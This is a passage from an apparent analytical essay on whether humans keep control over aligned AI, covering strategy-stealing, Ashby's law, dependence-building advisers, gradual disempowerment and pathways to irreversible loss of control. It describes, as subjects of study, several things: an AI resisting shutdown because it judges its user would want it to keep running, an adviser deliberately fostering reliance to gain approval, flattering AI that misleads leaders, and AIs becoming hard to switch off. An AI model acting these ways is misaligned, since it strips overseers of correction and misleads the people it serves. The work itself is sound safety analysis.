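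The principals in this model never act for themselves, replace an agent, or change their minds, and no two of them share an agent. Sourbut and colleagues use "control" to mean that an agent competently pursues its principal's preferences. The model can therefore show how well the principals fare, but not whether they could still revise their goals, which Chin and colleagues count as part of control. The game is also played only once, so nobody can gain power in one round and use it in the next.

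### Can aligned AI keep up?

The strategy-stealing assumption concerns how power carries over into the future. Paul Christiano set it out in a forum post, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would then get to decide how at least 99% of the universe's resources are used.

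Jessica Taylor makes the mathematical argument in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, players compete for shares that always add up to 1, and the rules treat all players alike. Suppose there are 100 players, one of which is an unaligned AI. Each of the other 99 can choose its actions at random with the same probabilities as the AI. By symmetry, each player then expects 1% of the total, so the 99 together expect 99%. More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total, for any whole number k above 1. This holds even if the players don't know important facts about their environment. The majority also doesn't need to be better coordinated than the minority, because it can split into groups of the minority's size that act independently.

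A minority has no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, everyone picks a number, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. A bare majority that secretly agrees on a random number will take nearly everything. So the mathematics is encouraging only if most powerful AIs are aligned. Even some majorities can't count on a proportional share, since, as a commenter pointed out, in certain games a coalition of nearly two thirds can't get more than half.

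The real world isn't symmetric in this way. If an AI gets rich by buying the land next to its factory, people whose factories are somewhere else can't do the same. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning an agent's circumstances into a plan for gaining resources, but she says it isn't obvious how one agent could copy that from another.

Christiano thinks an aligned AI could find good plans by whatever procedure an unaligned AI uses, without needing to watch its rivals and imitate them, and put the money it makes in its principal's account. It would look for "flexible" influence, which humans can use later, once they have worked out what they want. The argument needs alignment because, if every sufficiently clever AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips too.

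Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Solving alignment removes one of them outright and would probably help with a few others:

| How the assumption could fail | Would alignment repair it? |
|---|---|
| People can build clever AI but can't get it to serve them | Yes |
| Institutions with easily measured goals become more effective than others | Partly, if similar methods work on institutions |
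| A rival manipulates a person, and the person's AI follows their new wishes | Partly, if the AI can screen what reaches them |
| People are easier to persuade of some values than of others | Partly, for the same reason |
| Agents with simple goals find it easier to join forces | Partly, if AI helps people make and enforce deals |
| Later generations have different values | No |
| Humans need food, air and ecosystems, which a rival can threaten | No |
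| A minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets a larger share | No |
| Reckless agents take risks that others won't | No |
| Some civilisations may be simulations, which could change which strategies are best | Unclear |
| People spend resources on things other than long-run influence | No |

The last row can make a large difference. If AI with 1% of resources spends everything on influencing the future, and humans spend only a tenth of theirs on it, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total spending on influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority could partly reverse, for instance by taxing savers. But the humans haven't acted foolishly, since they used most of their wealth to live well, which is presumably what many of them wanted it for.

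Threats are harder to answer, because a majority that wants the world to survive can't credibly copy a threat to destroy it. Christiano has no firm view of how serious this is. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough to true that people can act as if it were and then look for exceptions. He also points out that a large majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad, rather than copy its strategy.

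Readers of the post were more doubtful. Twenty-three of them gave a probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Their median answer was 28%, and answers ranged from 5% to 75%. They were forum regulars who chose to answer, so the poll is evidence only that people who had thought about the question disagreed widely. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, found it plausible that humans with 99% of resources, aligned AI and no infighting would keep their share. He was less sure how the world would get into that position, since he usually worried about scenarios where alignment had failed.

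The argument is also about humans as a group. It holds whether five people or eight billion own the 99%, so it can't rule out power concentration. It also doesn't cover what happens between a person and their AI while the AI is gathering influence for them.

### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in the comments that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes. It will therefore gain less long-run influence than an AI that plans for itself, especially if unaligned AIs are around to exploit those mistakes. For example, the user may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it. So there seems to be a conflict between respecting what the user wants now and keeping up with rivals over the long run.

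Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind. The user would tell the AI to make money and keep them in control of the company, or simply to acquire influence they could use later, rather than to start a car company because car companies are profitable. The user doesn't have to work out which resources matter. If they expect their rivals' resources to turn out more useful than their own, the AI would serve them better by doing what the rivals do.

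Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, where the AI serves much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were for a step in training, and that the final AI would act on what its user would want after careful reflection.

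Dai pointed out that this could lead an AI to resist when its user tried to turn it off, if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that a person might, on reflection, prefer an AI that didn't always accept correction. He thought it might be wise to make the AI accept correction anyway, in case something had gone wrong.

Dai's last example was a chess game against a superhuman AI. He can see that his opponent is getting better board positions, but he can only respond by handing every decision to an AI of his own that plays to win. Christiano had already said he wouldn't have much time to continue, and the example went unanswered.

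Christiano seems right that people can ask for influence in general terms, and in that sense Dai's objection doesn't defeat strategy-stealing. But the general instruction keeps the user competitive because it leaves the strategy to the AI. The user keeps only a claim on the influence and a promise that the AI will ask later how to use it. If rivals are still dangerous at that point, pausing to ask could still put the user at a disadvantage. The user can also lose the ability to answer well in the meantime. So strategy-stealing might preserve humans' share of influence without preserving much of their effective control over how AI uses it.

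### A hundred disturbances and ten responses

Some writers think that human control must fail for a more basic reason, which is that people are simpler than the systems they want to control. Yampolskiy cites Ashby's law of requisite variety among the results from control theory that he thinks apply to AGI. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as an inequality:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V is variety, the number of possibilities on a logarithmic scale. D is the disturbances that might occur, R is the responses available to the regulator (whoever is in charge), and E is the resulting values of whatever the regulator cares about. K is buffering, the disturbances that something absorbs passively, as insulation does in a house.

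Suppose a factory manager faces 100 kinds of disturbance, has 10 possible responses, and has no buffering. Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different results. Each response has to deal with ten disturbances on average, so there will be at least 10 different outcomes, however well the manager chooses. In base-10 logarithms, the disturbances have a variety of 2 and the responses a variety of 1, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 1. With 100 responses, the manager could in principle get the same outcome every time. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) restates the law using Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that also accounts for how likely each possibility is, and quotes Ashby's summary that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel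 for variety".

Chin and colleagues define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states, so ten different outcomes may all be acceptable. For example, a manager who only wants the factory to stay profitable can succeed with ten different levels of profit. The law limits how precisely someone can control a result, and whether that matters depends on how much precision they need.

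The law also applies differently to a willing agent than to an opponent. An AI that tries to escape adds disturbances that the human needs enough responses to handle, while an AI that tries to help adds responses. If the manager hires an AI that can handle all 100 disturbances, the factory as a whole has enough variety, even though the manager still has only ten responses. Similarly, anti-lock brakes help a driver who can't pump the pedal many times a second.

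There is still a limit on how much the manager can decide. Suppose the AI could run the factory in 1,000 different ways, but the manager can tell only ten instructions apart. Each instruction then leaves the AI to choose among about 100 ways of carrying it out. A willing agent might choose very well, but a person can't determine more about the result than they can express, so the person's share of the decision shrinks as the AI's options grow. This is close to the problem of Conitzer's ants, and Ashby's law gives a rough estimate of its size.

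Checking the AI is harder than instructing it, because the AI's own errors then count as disturbances that the checker must handle. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, cites recent work that uses requisite variety to argue that a one-off audit can't be the only check on a large group of autonomous agents. It also describes a view among practitioners that human review fails at the speed and scale of these agents, so machines should handle the variety while people set the boundaries and take responsibility. It cites a US-led standards effort that considers real-time oversight by *unaided* humans practically impossible, which leaves open what people could do with help from aligned AI.

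The law assumes that different disturbances need different responses. An off switch breaks this assumption, because stopping the factory produces the same outcome after any of the 100 disturbances. So a very simple person can reliably stop a very complicated AI that is shutdownable, but they can't use the switch to get the particular result they wanted.

Ashby's law leaves out what the agents want, what resources any action takes, and where the goals come from. It gives a minimum number of possible outcomes, but no reason to think that anyone will get the number that low. On its own, it seems to be a fairly good argument that people can't control a willing AI in detail, but a poor argument that they can't control it at all.

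### Losing control through advice

People might try to stay in control by letting AI give advice but not act. Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that people can ignore any one piece of advice but may not stay in control over the course of a long relationship with the AI. For example, someone starts asking an AI for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later they can't find the route on their own, even though their goals haven't changed.

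In the model, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each round:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, two such messages raise a person's reliance from 0 to 10% and then to 19%. Each message adds less than the one before because less independent behaviour remains.

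Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. This resembles the republican idea of freedom that Sparrow uses, since it counts what the adviser could do as well as what it does. The disempowerment index compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can expect now, and it has three parts:

disempowerment = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit

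Displacement is how much worse off the person is because of where past advice has led them. For example, someone whose adviser talked them out of medical school may be worse off even after they stop listening. The lost guarantee is how much less the person can now be sure of achieving, given how much they rely on the advice. The benevolence credit is how much better the adviser treats them than the worst it could do. The index can be negative if the advice has left the person better off.

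Oberman shows that a person's guarantee never improves as they rely more on the adviser, but the proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway. The second is that when the person doesn't follow the advice, they act as if they hadn't heard it. This second assumption excludes a very common use of advice, which is to learn something from it without following it. For example, a driver who hears an odd suggestion may guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a route that is neither the suggested one nor their usual one.

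In the main result, the adviser's objective is approval. People who already rely on the adviser rate the same answer more highly, so it can gain approval by building reliance. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. Building reliance lowers approval now and raises it later, so it benefits the adviser only if the adviser gives enough weight to future approval and the relationship lasts long enough.

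In Oberman's example, the dependence-building message immediately lowers approval by 0.1. If sent first, it raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. The later gains are then worth about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, too little to offset the initial loss, but about 0.102 in a session of 16, which is enough. If the session never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser does best by sending 64 such messages in a row, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time, and then giving only helpful answers.

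The exact cut-off depends on these numbers, which Oberman chose for illustration. More generally, the same adviser with the same motives can be harmless in short sessions and harmful in long ones. A safety check at launch can miss this because it measures the person's reliance before the adviser has had time to change it.

Oberman considers two other safeguards. A cap on reliance, imposed from outside the relationship, limits how much of the guarantee is lost, but the limit can be quite loose. If the adviser can redirect 5% of behaviour each round and the person values each round at 90% of the one before, the limit is half of everything they could have achieved. Periodically wiping the adviser's influence removes the incentive to build dependence if the sessions between wipes are short enough, but influence can still grow within a session. Neither safeguard undoes displacement, such as a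 missed chance to attend medical school.

Solving alignment would remove much of the problem in this example. An intent-aligned adviser wouldn't sacrifice its principal's interests to win approval, and it would help a principal who wanted to stay independent. But Oberman also considers a kind adviser that only recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person's life goes as well as before, so the index is zero. Yet their guarantee shrinks as they rely more on the adviser, because they couldn't resist if it changed. Whether this counts as losing control depends on how certain they can be that it won't change. The lost guarantee looks fairly theoretical if alignment is solved permanently, but it matters more if a new owner can retrain the adviser.

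The model probably understates how much people would come to rely on an aligned AI. In the driving example, reliance grows because the directions are good, but in the main result helpful answers build no reliance. If each helpful answer instead had an η of 0.01 and reliance never faded, the person would follow the advice about 63% of the time after 100 answers, even though the adviser never tried to make them dependent. Relying on the adviser this much might be sensible if the advice is better than the person's own judgement, and the index would count the improvement in the adviser's favour.

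Oberman leaves out changes in what the person wants and always compares the person with an unaided self whose skills never decline. But someone who hasn't planned a route for a year may have become worse at it, and neither a cap nor a memory wipe would restore the skill. The model also includes only one person and one adviser, with no second opinions or institutions. Oberman notes that an institution would have to enforce any cap, and the people who run it would be taking advice from AI too.

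## The argument that competition would erode human influence over aligned AI

Someone who takes advice from an AI can usually decide how much to rely on it. A company has less choice if its rivals' AIs make decisions in seconds while its own directors take a week. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of pressure could cost humans control of their civilisation even if no AI ever tries to seize it. They make six claims:

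1. Large systems such as governments and economies are fairly well aligned with people today, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. This isn't automatic.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through acts like voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
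4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may be better at pursuing those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends most on implicit influence. A government that cancels elections has one less reason to care what its citizens want, but it still needs nurses to come to work and soldiers to follow orders. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that even dictators have had to keep people alive, productive and not too close to rebellion. Every known large state has needed its people, so it is hard to know how much of their good treatment is due to their votes and how much to their usefulness.

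### From the workplace to culture and the state

The process could start with ordinary business decisions. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. Workers who lose their jobs lose both their wages and the power to strike. They may still have income from property, but how far that would protect them is mostly a question for economic models.

AI would also change culture. Until now, an ideology that persuaded everyone to stop working or having children would have died out with its followers, or they would have lost to more productive neighbours. Once AI does the work, a society can hold beliefs that are terrible for its members and still keep growing. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises most of the argument, but he thinks this is one of its best points. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to produce much of the art people enjoy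 and some of the companionship, so people would form their opinions partly in conversation with machines. No AI has to intend any harm, since an AI that keeps users talking is only following instructions if its company told it to do so.

A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care about the workers it used to tax. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter this much, and thinks people's ability to refuse work or rebel matters more. But AI would weaken that ability too if it replaced the officials, police and soldiers who can currently disobey an order. People would still hold all the political offices, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is.

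Each of these systems might correct the others if it still worked well, but each can also weaken the others. Imagine that voters want a rule requiring hospitals to keep human doctors in charge. Hospitals that have already switched to AI have lower costs, so their owners have more money to campaign against the rule. The public hears about the dispute largely from AI-made media, some of it funded by the same owners, and the government doesn't want to slow an industry that provides most of its revenue. So the rule gets harder to pass as more hospitals switch.

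The links can also work the other way. Voters who control the state can tax the hospitals and fund independent media, which helps them keep control of the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose influence instead because, they argue, competition immediately rewards each replacement of a person, and anyone who resists eventually loses their place to someone who doesn't.

The loss could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks even if they get richer. If the economy grows a hundredfold and the human share of its output falls from 100% to 5%, people have five times as much as before but little say over how the other 95% is used. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably get even what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because human flourishing takes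 a lot of resources that competitors could use for something else. But a society that rich could feed everybody with a tiny fraction of its output. People would starve only if nobody with power wanted to feed them, or if competition were so fierce that nobody could spare the resources.

### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is not enough. In a comment on Davidson's notes, Kulveit clarified that he thinks the argument works if "aligned" means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agrees that alignment would solve the problem if it means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection.

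Much of the difference between these standards is about who the principal is. If the AIs that run a government answer to the state as an institution, Kulveit expects the people in office to end up rubber-stamping decisions, leaving no human principal with real power. If the AIs answer to the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

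Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AIs' goals, and why AIs loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people. The second question seems easier to answer, because economic growth and national security are also official purposes, and an AI could serve both faithfully while citizens' say in government shrank. The first is harder, because it would take only a few officials who want to keep their jobs to change the AIs' goals.

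Mowshowitz thinks the argument has an unstated seventh premise, that people will increasingly set up AIs to act on their own because it is more efficient, and that those who don't will lose to those who do. The argument doesn't require any AI to disobey, misunderstand an instruction, revolt or conspire. Mowshowitz thinks the economist Tyler Cowen missed the seventh premise in his reply to the paper, because Cowen assumed that people would own all AIs and therefore control them. Mowshowitz expects many people to make their AIs independent on purpose.

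He thinks all this would happen by default once alignment is solved, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. The seventh premise is far from enough to support that conclusion, because an AI that acts without supervision may still earn money for its owner, as a fund manager does, and the owner can spend that money on staying alive.

### Everyone, or almost everyone?

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He accepts that a state that doesn't need its workers may stop looking after them, so most people could lose their influence without anyone staging a coup. But he doesn't see how the people at the top would lose theirs.

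Davidson can't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would end up powerless. A few states and a few companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If alignment is solved, these people can have truthful, superintelligent advisers who warn them when they are about to lose power, which they will badly want to avoid. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AIs compete outside, then come out and take charge of whatever their AIs have won.

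He guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He spent only a couple of days on his notes and calls them very rough, so the number is best read as "a lot less likely". The estimate is also relative, so if the other two outcomes had a combined chance of 30%, total disempowerment would still have a chance of about 3%.

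Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is always a loss. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He would leave most work on the problem until later, because it would all happen in plain view and powerful AI could help solve it. Somewhat misaligned AI might not stay misaligned, because millions of AIs could spend years working on alignment while the problem developed. This assumes there will be enough time, but Mowshowitz thinks the word "gradual" is misleading and that people could pass the point of no return in less than five years.

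Kulveit's main answer is that Davidson misunderstands organisations. In his view, the person nominally in charge of a state or corporation is often more its servant than its principal. His example is the British monarchy, whose officials have collected customs in some form since about the 13th century. At first the king had a lot of say over what they collected and could spend it himself. The modern tax office still works in His Majesty's name, but the king has very little to do with it.

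One reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. The reader thought persuasion also played a smaller part, because the best writers were mostly commoners and some aristocrats came to agree with them. The French court tolerated Voltaire's hostility because nobody on its side was as witty. But the reader doubted that AI would have this advantage over people, because if pro-human groups paid for 1% of AI-made material, it might be just as engaging as the other 99%, and people could choose the message they preferred.

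The monarchy is decent evidence that a title can long outlast its power. But the kings' power went to other people, who wanted it and had armies and money. An obedient AI doesn't seek power, so the monarchy is much weaker evidence that all humans could gradually lose power together.

Davidson and Kulveit had a similar exchange about culture. Davidson argued that if people have most of the money, they will decide what culture gets made. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want to buy. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which influence right-wing discussion in America and even Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson answered that humans would own the AIs that produce culture, and that Musk's worse ideas have mostly reduced his influence. Kulveit seems right that wealth doesn't protect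 a person's opinions from outside influence. But his example gives no reason to think that persuasion would push everybody in the same direction, towards giving up power.

Davidson then tried to argue the other side. Developers might know how to make truthful AI, but their customers might prefer AI that flatters them, and governments might prefer AI that justifies what they are already doing. In this scenario, truthful models make the developers look bad, so the developers stop selling them and convince themselves that the flattering models are honest. Even the leaders then get no warning. A few people keep truthful AI, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote.

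Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and a developer's staff could use honest models internally. But this seems to be the best version of the argument against his view, since it only requires powerful people to prefer pleasant advice, and many already do.

### A representative for everyone

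If loyal advisers would protect leaders, perhaps everyone should have one. A personal AI representative could follow new legislation, manage someone's savings, and bargain on their behalf faster than any human could. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar idea among their proposals.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects individual AI representatives to help only marginally, because individuals aren't the only agents. He illustrates this by supposing that people have 60% of the world's agency, corporations 20% and states 20%. We can extend his example by assuming that representatives make people twice as effective, while corporations and states become four times as effective because they can buy more computing power and reorganise around it. People's share then falls from 60% to about 43%, even though each person can do more than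 before. If all three groups gain equally, people's share stays at 60%.

Davidson's side objects that the calculation treats corporations as separate from people. Corporations have shareholders, and a shareholder's representative would presumably vote against any plan that left the shareholder powerless, though this would mainly help people who own shares.

In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wondered whether the concern was that some people might not get an AI representative, or that people would lose power even if everyone had one. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said it was the second, though he wasn't certain. He thinks even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. For Duvenaud, the main question is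 whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

He gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also compete to make binding threats first, or reject a complicated power-sharing deal because they foresee that it would eventually weaken the state they represent.

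Duvenaud also imagines monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. Other humans care about their own growth and security, and they get richer faster because they don't have to look after any monkeys. Companies keep bidding for the forest, and the government keeps taxing it. Eventually, even monkeys with index funds have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

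The analogy shows well how honest representation can fail, but it includes humans who work for no monkey. If alignment is solved, their counterparts would be AIs that answer to no person, so the analogy assumes something like Mowshowitz's seventh premise or Kulveit's view of institutions.

Another commenter argued that a sufficiently correctable AI would solve the whole problem because it would work as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than servants carrying a sedan chair. That may well be right about one person and one AI, but competition between two people with such AIs can still lead to an outcome neither of them wants.

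### Eight ways the loss could become permanent

People who are losing influence could still recover it if they can switch the AIs off. Suppose researchers know how to make even very powerful AI shutdownable, and few AIs are scheming for power. Not every AI in use has to be shutdownable, because knowing how to do something doesn't mean that everyone does it. There are at least eight ways people could still lose control for good:

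1. A few principals keep control and everyone else loses it. A ruler whose soldiers and workers are AIs doesn't have to fear a mutiny or a strike, and law-abiding AIs will enforce whatever laws the ruler has made.
2. Principals give up the off switch on purpose. They may think that AIs have rights, or would make better rulers, or they may have grown fond of them. They may also be afraid that a hacker or a fellow director will press the switch at the wrong moment.
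3. Someone builds AI that isn't shutdownable. The usual method may fail on stronger models, or work only most of the time.
4. The law protects AIs from shutdown, or lets them own property, vote or hold office. Some constitutions contain clauses that nobody can amend, and this could become one of them.
5. AI-made culture persuades people that they ought to hand over power, or persuades the AIs that advise them.
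6. Too much depends on the AIs for anyone to risk stopping them, and people who profit from them lobby to keep it that way.
7. Organisations that use their veto over AI lose out to organisations that don't.
8. People never coordinate well enough to stop all the competing AIs at once.

These could easily combine. For example, a culture that admires AI makes legal protection for it more likely, and lobbying makes coordination harder. But some are weaker than others as arguments about aligned AI. If a few principals keep control, some humans are still in charge. Laws can usually be repealed as long as people control the legislature. If someone builds AI that resists shutdown, that looks like a failure of alignment.

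An AI that is indifferent to being switched off may still become hard to switch off by accident, perhaps because it has moved its work to a server its owner has forgotten about. If this happens to 1% of AIs, owners retire a fifth of the others every year, and copies of the surviving AIs replace them, half of all AIs will be hard to switch off after about 21 years. Owners could prevent this by checking that their AIs can still be switched off, so the outcome depends on how careful they are.

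Dependence can grow in much the same way. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that whenever an institution bypasses people to save time, they get less practice at making decisions, so bypassing them again looks more sensible. In Sahoo's simulation, people become unable to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they have some procedural safeguards. These figures come from a model, not data on real institutions, so they are weak forecasts. The feedback itself seems plausible, and experiments can test whether people lose skills this way.

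### The veto nobody can afford to use

In the seventh pathway, competition alone can defeat human control, even if every AI is obedient. Suppose two rival companies, Ash and Birch, each start with assets of 100 and are run by aligned AIs that can be shut down. Ash's board never intervenes. Birch's board stops its AI whenever the company drifts away from what the directors care about, and restarts it once they agree on a correction. The pauses cost money, so Birch grows by 18% a year while Ash grows by 20%.

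Birch's share of the two companies' combined assets falls to 46% after ten years, 30% after fifty and 16% after a hundred. The loss is relative, since its directors are far richer than when they started, and it is fairly slow. It would be much faster in a market where customers all go to the cheapest supplier, because even a small disadvantage could put Birch out of business within a few years. Ash's directors would survive, but they never use their veto, so it does nothing to keep the company on the course they would choose. If they wanted to use it, they would have the same problem as Birch.

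Competition can ruin people who pay for control every year, but it does very little harm if they pay only once. Suppose Birch's directors stop the AI once, at the beginning, and spend 10% of the company's assets making sure it understands what they want. If Birch then grows at 20% like Ash, it keeps about 47% of the combined assets forever.

The cost will probably recur, because circumstances change, directors change their minds, and every new generation of AI needs checking. The AI also gets faster while the directors don't, so each hour they spend thinking costs the company more.

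Birch's directors could instead use strategy-stealing, telling their AI to grow exactly as Ash's does and to ask them at the end what to do with the money. That would probably keep Birch competitive, but only because its directors would have stopped using their veto too, perhaps for most of their lives.

Both boards might prefer that everyone pauses. Suppose a year in which both use their vetoes to pause is worth 3 to each board, and a year in which neither does is worth 1. If only one board pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. In a single year, each board does better by not pausing, whatever the other does, so neither pauses and each gets 1.

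If the game repeats indefinitely, the two boards can agree to pause every year and abandon the deal for good if either cheats. Cheating then brings in 4 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. The agreement can hold as long as each board values next year at least a third as much as this one. This is the kind of cooperation Davidson expects between leaders.

However, the threat only works if the cheated company survives to carry it out. If one bad year would bankrupt Birch, Ash can cheat, take the whole market and face no retaliation. So fiercer competition makes an agreement both more necessary and harder to keep.

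Parties to an agreement also have to know whether the other side is cheating. Davidson criticises the argument, but in trying to defend it he describes how verification could fail between countries. One country's AI can't trust another's without inspecting its code and training data, but the second country won't allow the inspection because the inspecting AI might pass on that country's secrets. Even countries that trusted each other might not agree on how to divide the gains.

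A government can solve much of this problem within its own borders by requiring every company to pause for the same review. It can't impose that requirement on another government, so the seventh pathway seems much more dangerous between states than between companies. Between states, it is most dangerous when falling slightly behind is fatal, which isn't obviously true of two countries that both have nuclear weapons.

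### Do people have this control now, and would they give it up?

Some critics think the argument exaggerates how much influence people have to lose. In a democracy, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a company switch off a particular data centre. Courts and property rights stand in the way, and even a very large majority couldn't do it quickly. Large companies already ignore some laws and power is already concentrated, so on this view AI would at most continue an old trend.

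This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks humanity steers itself today. But people chose many of those obstacles, and a large majority that lasts long enough can usually change them. The old trend also had a limit, because companies and bureaucracies have needed at least some people healthy and willing enough to run them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens without that limit.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 critique, challenges the first of the six claims. According to the critique, the argument assumes that today's systems are aligned well enough for people to correct them. If that is wrong, the later steps need to be reconsidered, including the proposals for governing AI. Mowshowitz also thinks that present systems often do a terrible job of giving people what they want, and that they survive because there is so much surplus to waste. This makes it harder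 to say what people would lose, but institutions that serve people badly while depending on them would probably not improve once that dependence ended.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that the real mistake is to assume that people would put up with losing their influence. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that might slow or reverse the process, such as protest, regulation and revolt. In his view, they treat people almost as onlookers, and at the extreme liken them to cattle on an industrial farm.

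Jedlička's counterexamples include the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI, and other opponents have tried hunger strikes and poisoning training data. He can imagine a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the industry for their living, and a resistance movement of people it has displaced. He also expects responses to differ by region. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so neither has to follow the American path.

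Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause by acting on what they expect from AI, before the technology arrives. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over might lead people to stop it, which would make the prediction false.

Jedlička's historical cases are less encouraging than he suggests. The Luddites lost, and he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of implicit influence to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues also briefly discuss revolt, and assume that AI-run security forces could put it down. Jedlička himself thinks a failed uprising might entrench the existing order for decades.

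But he makes a good point about timing. People still have nearly all of their leverage, and they can use it before they lose it to AGI. Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens if nobody does. Jedlička doesn't rule that out, and he thinks events could follow their account for years before an upheaval that seemed to come without warning.

### What the disagreement comes down to

Davidson and Kulveit both think AI could leave most people with little influence, even if nobody seizes power. They disagree about whether the last few dozen people with influence would lose it too, and that depends a lot on whom the most powerful AIs obey. A chief executive whose AI works for her can ask it whether she is about to become irrelevant, and act on the answer. If the AI works for the company, and investors replace any chief executive who slows the company down, she might get the same warning but be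 unable to act on it.

Researchers could study much of this before AGI arrives. They could check whom companies and governments name as the principal when they set up AI agents, and who can change the agents' instructions. They could also measure how far organisations that keep human review fall behind those that drop it, and whether the gap grows as AI improves. Duvenaud's question about whether smarter parties cooperate better is harder to study, because nobody has yet seen negotiators who are all far more capable than humans.

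Part of the disagreement is about values, and no measurement would settle that part. Davidson treats rule by a few people as a different risk from gradual disempowerment. The distinction makes sense for someone deciding what to work on, but it matters much less to the several billion people who would lose their say either way.

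## Economic models: can ownership keep humans influential without work?

Retired people influence the economy without working by spending the income from their shares and houses. If AI took over all the work, perhaps everyone could live this way. Tom Davidson makes a simple case for this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets), and the owners are human. If AIs do earn wages, people can keep building more of them until competition pushes those wages down to the cost of running an AI. If that doesn't work, people can tax AI wages at more than 50%. He doesn't see why competition would make anyone let AIs own capital, since an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and never check on it.

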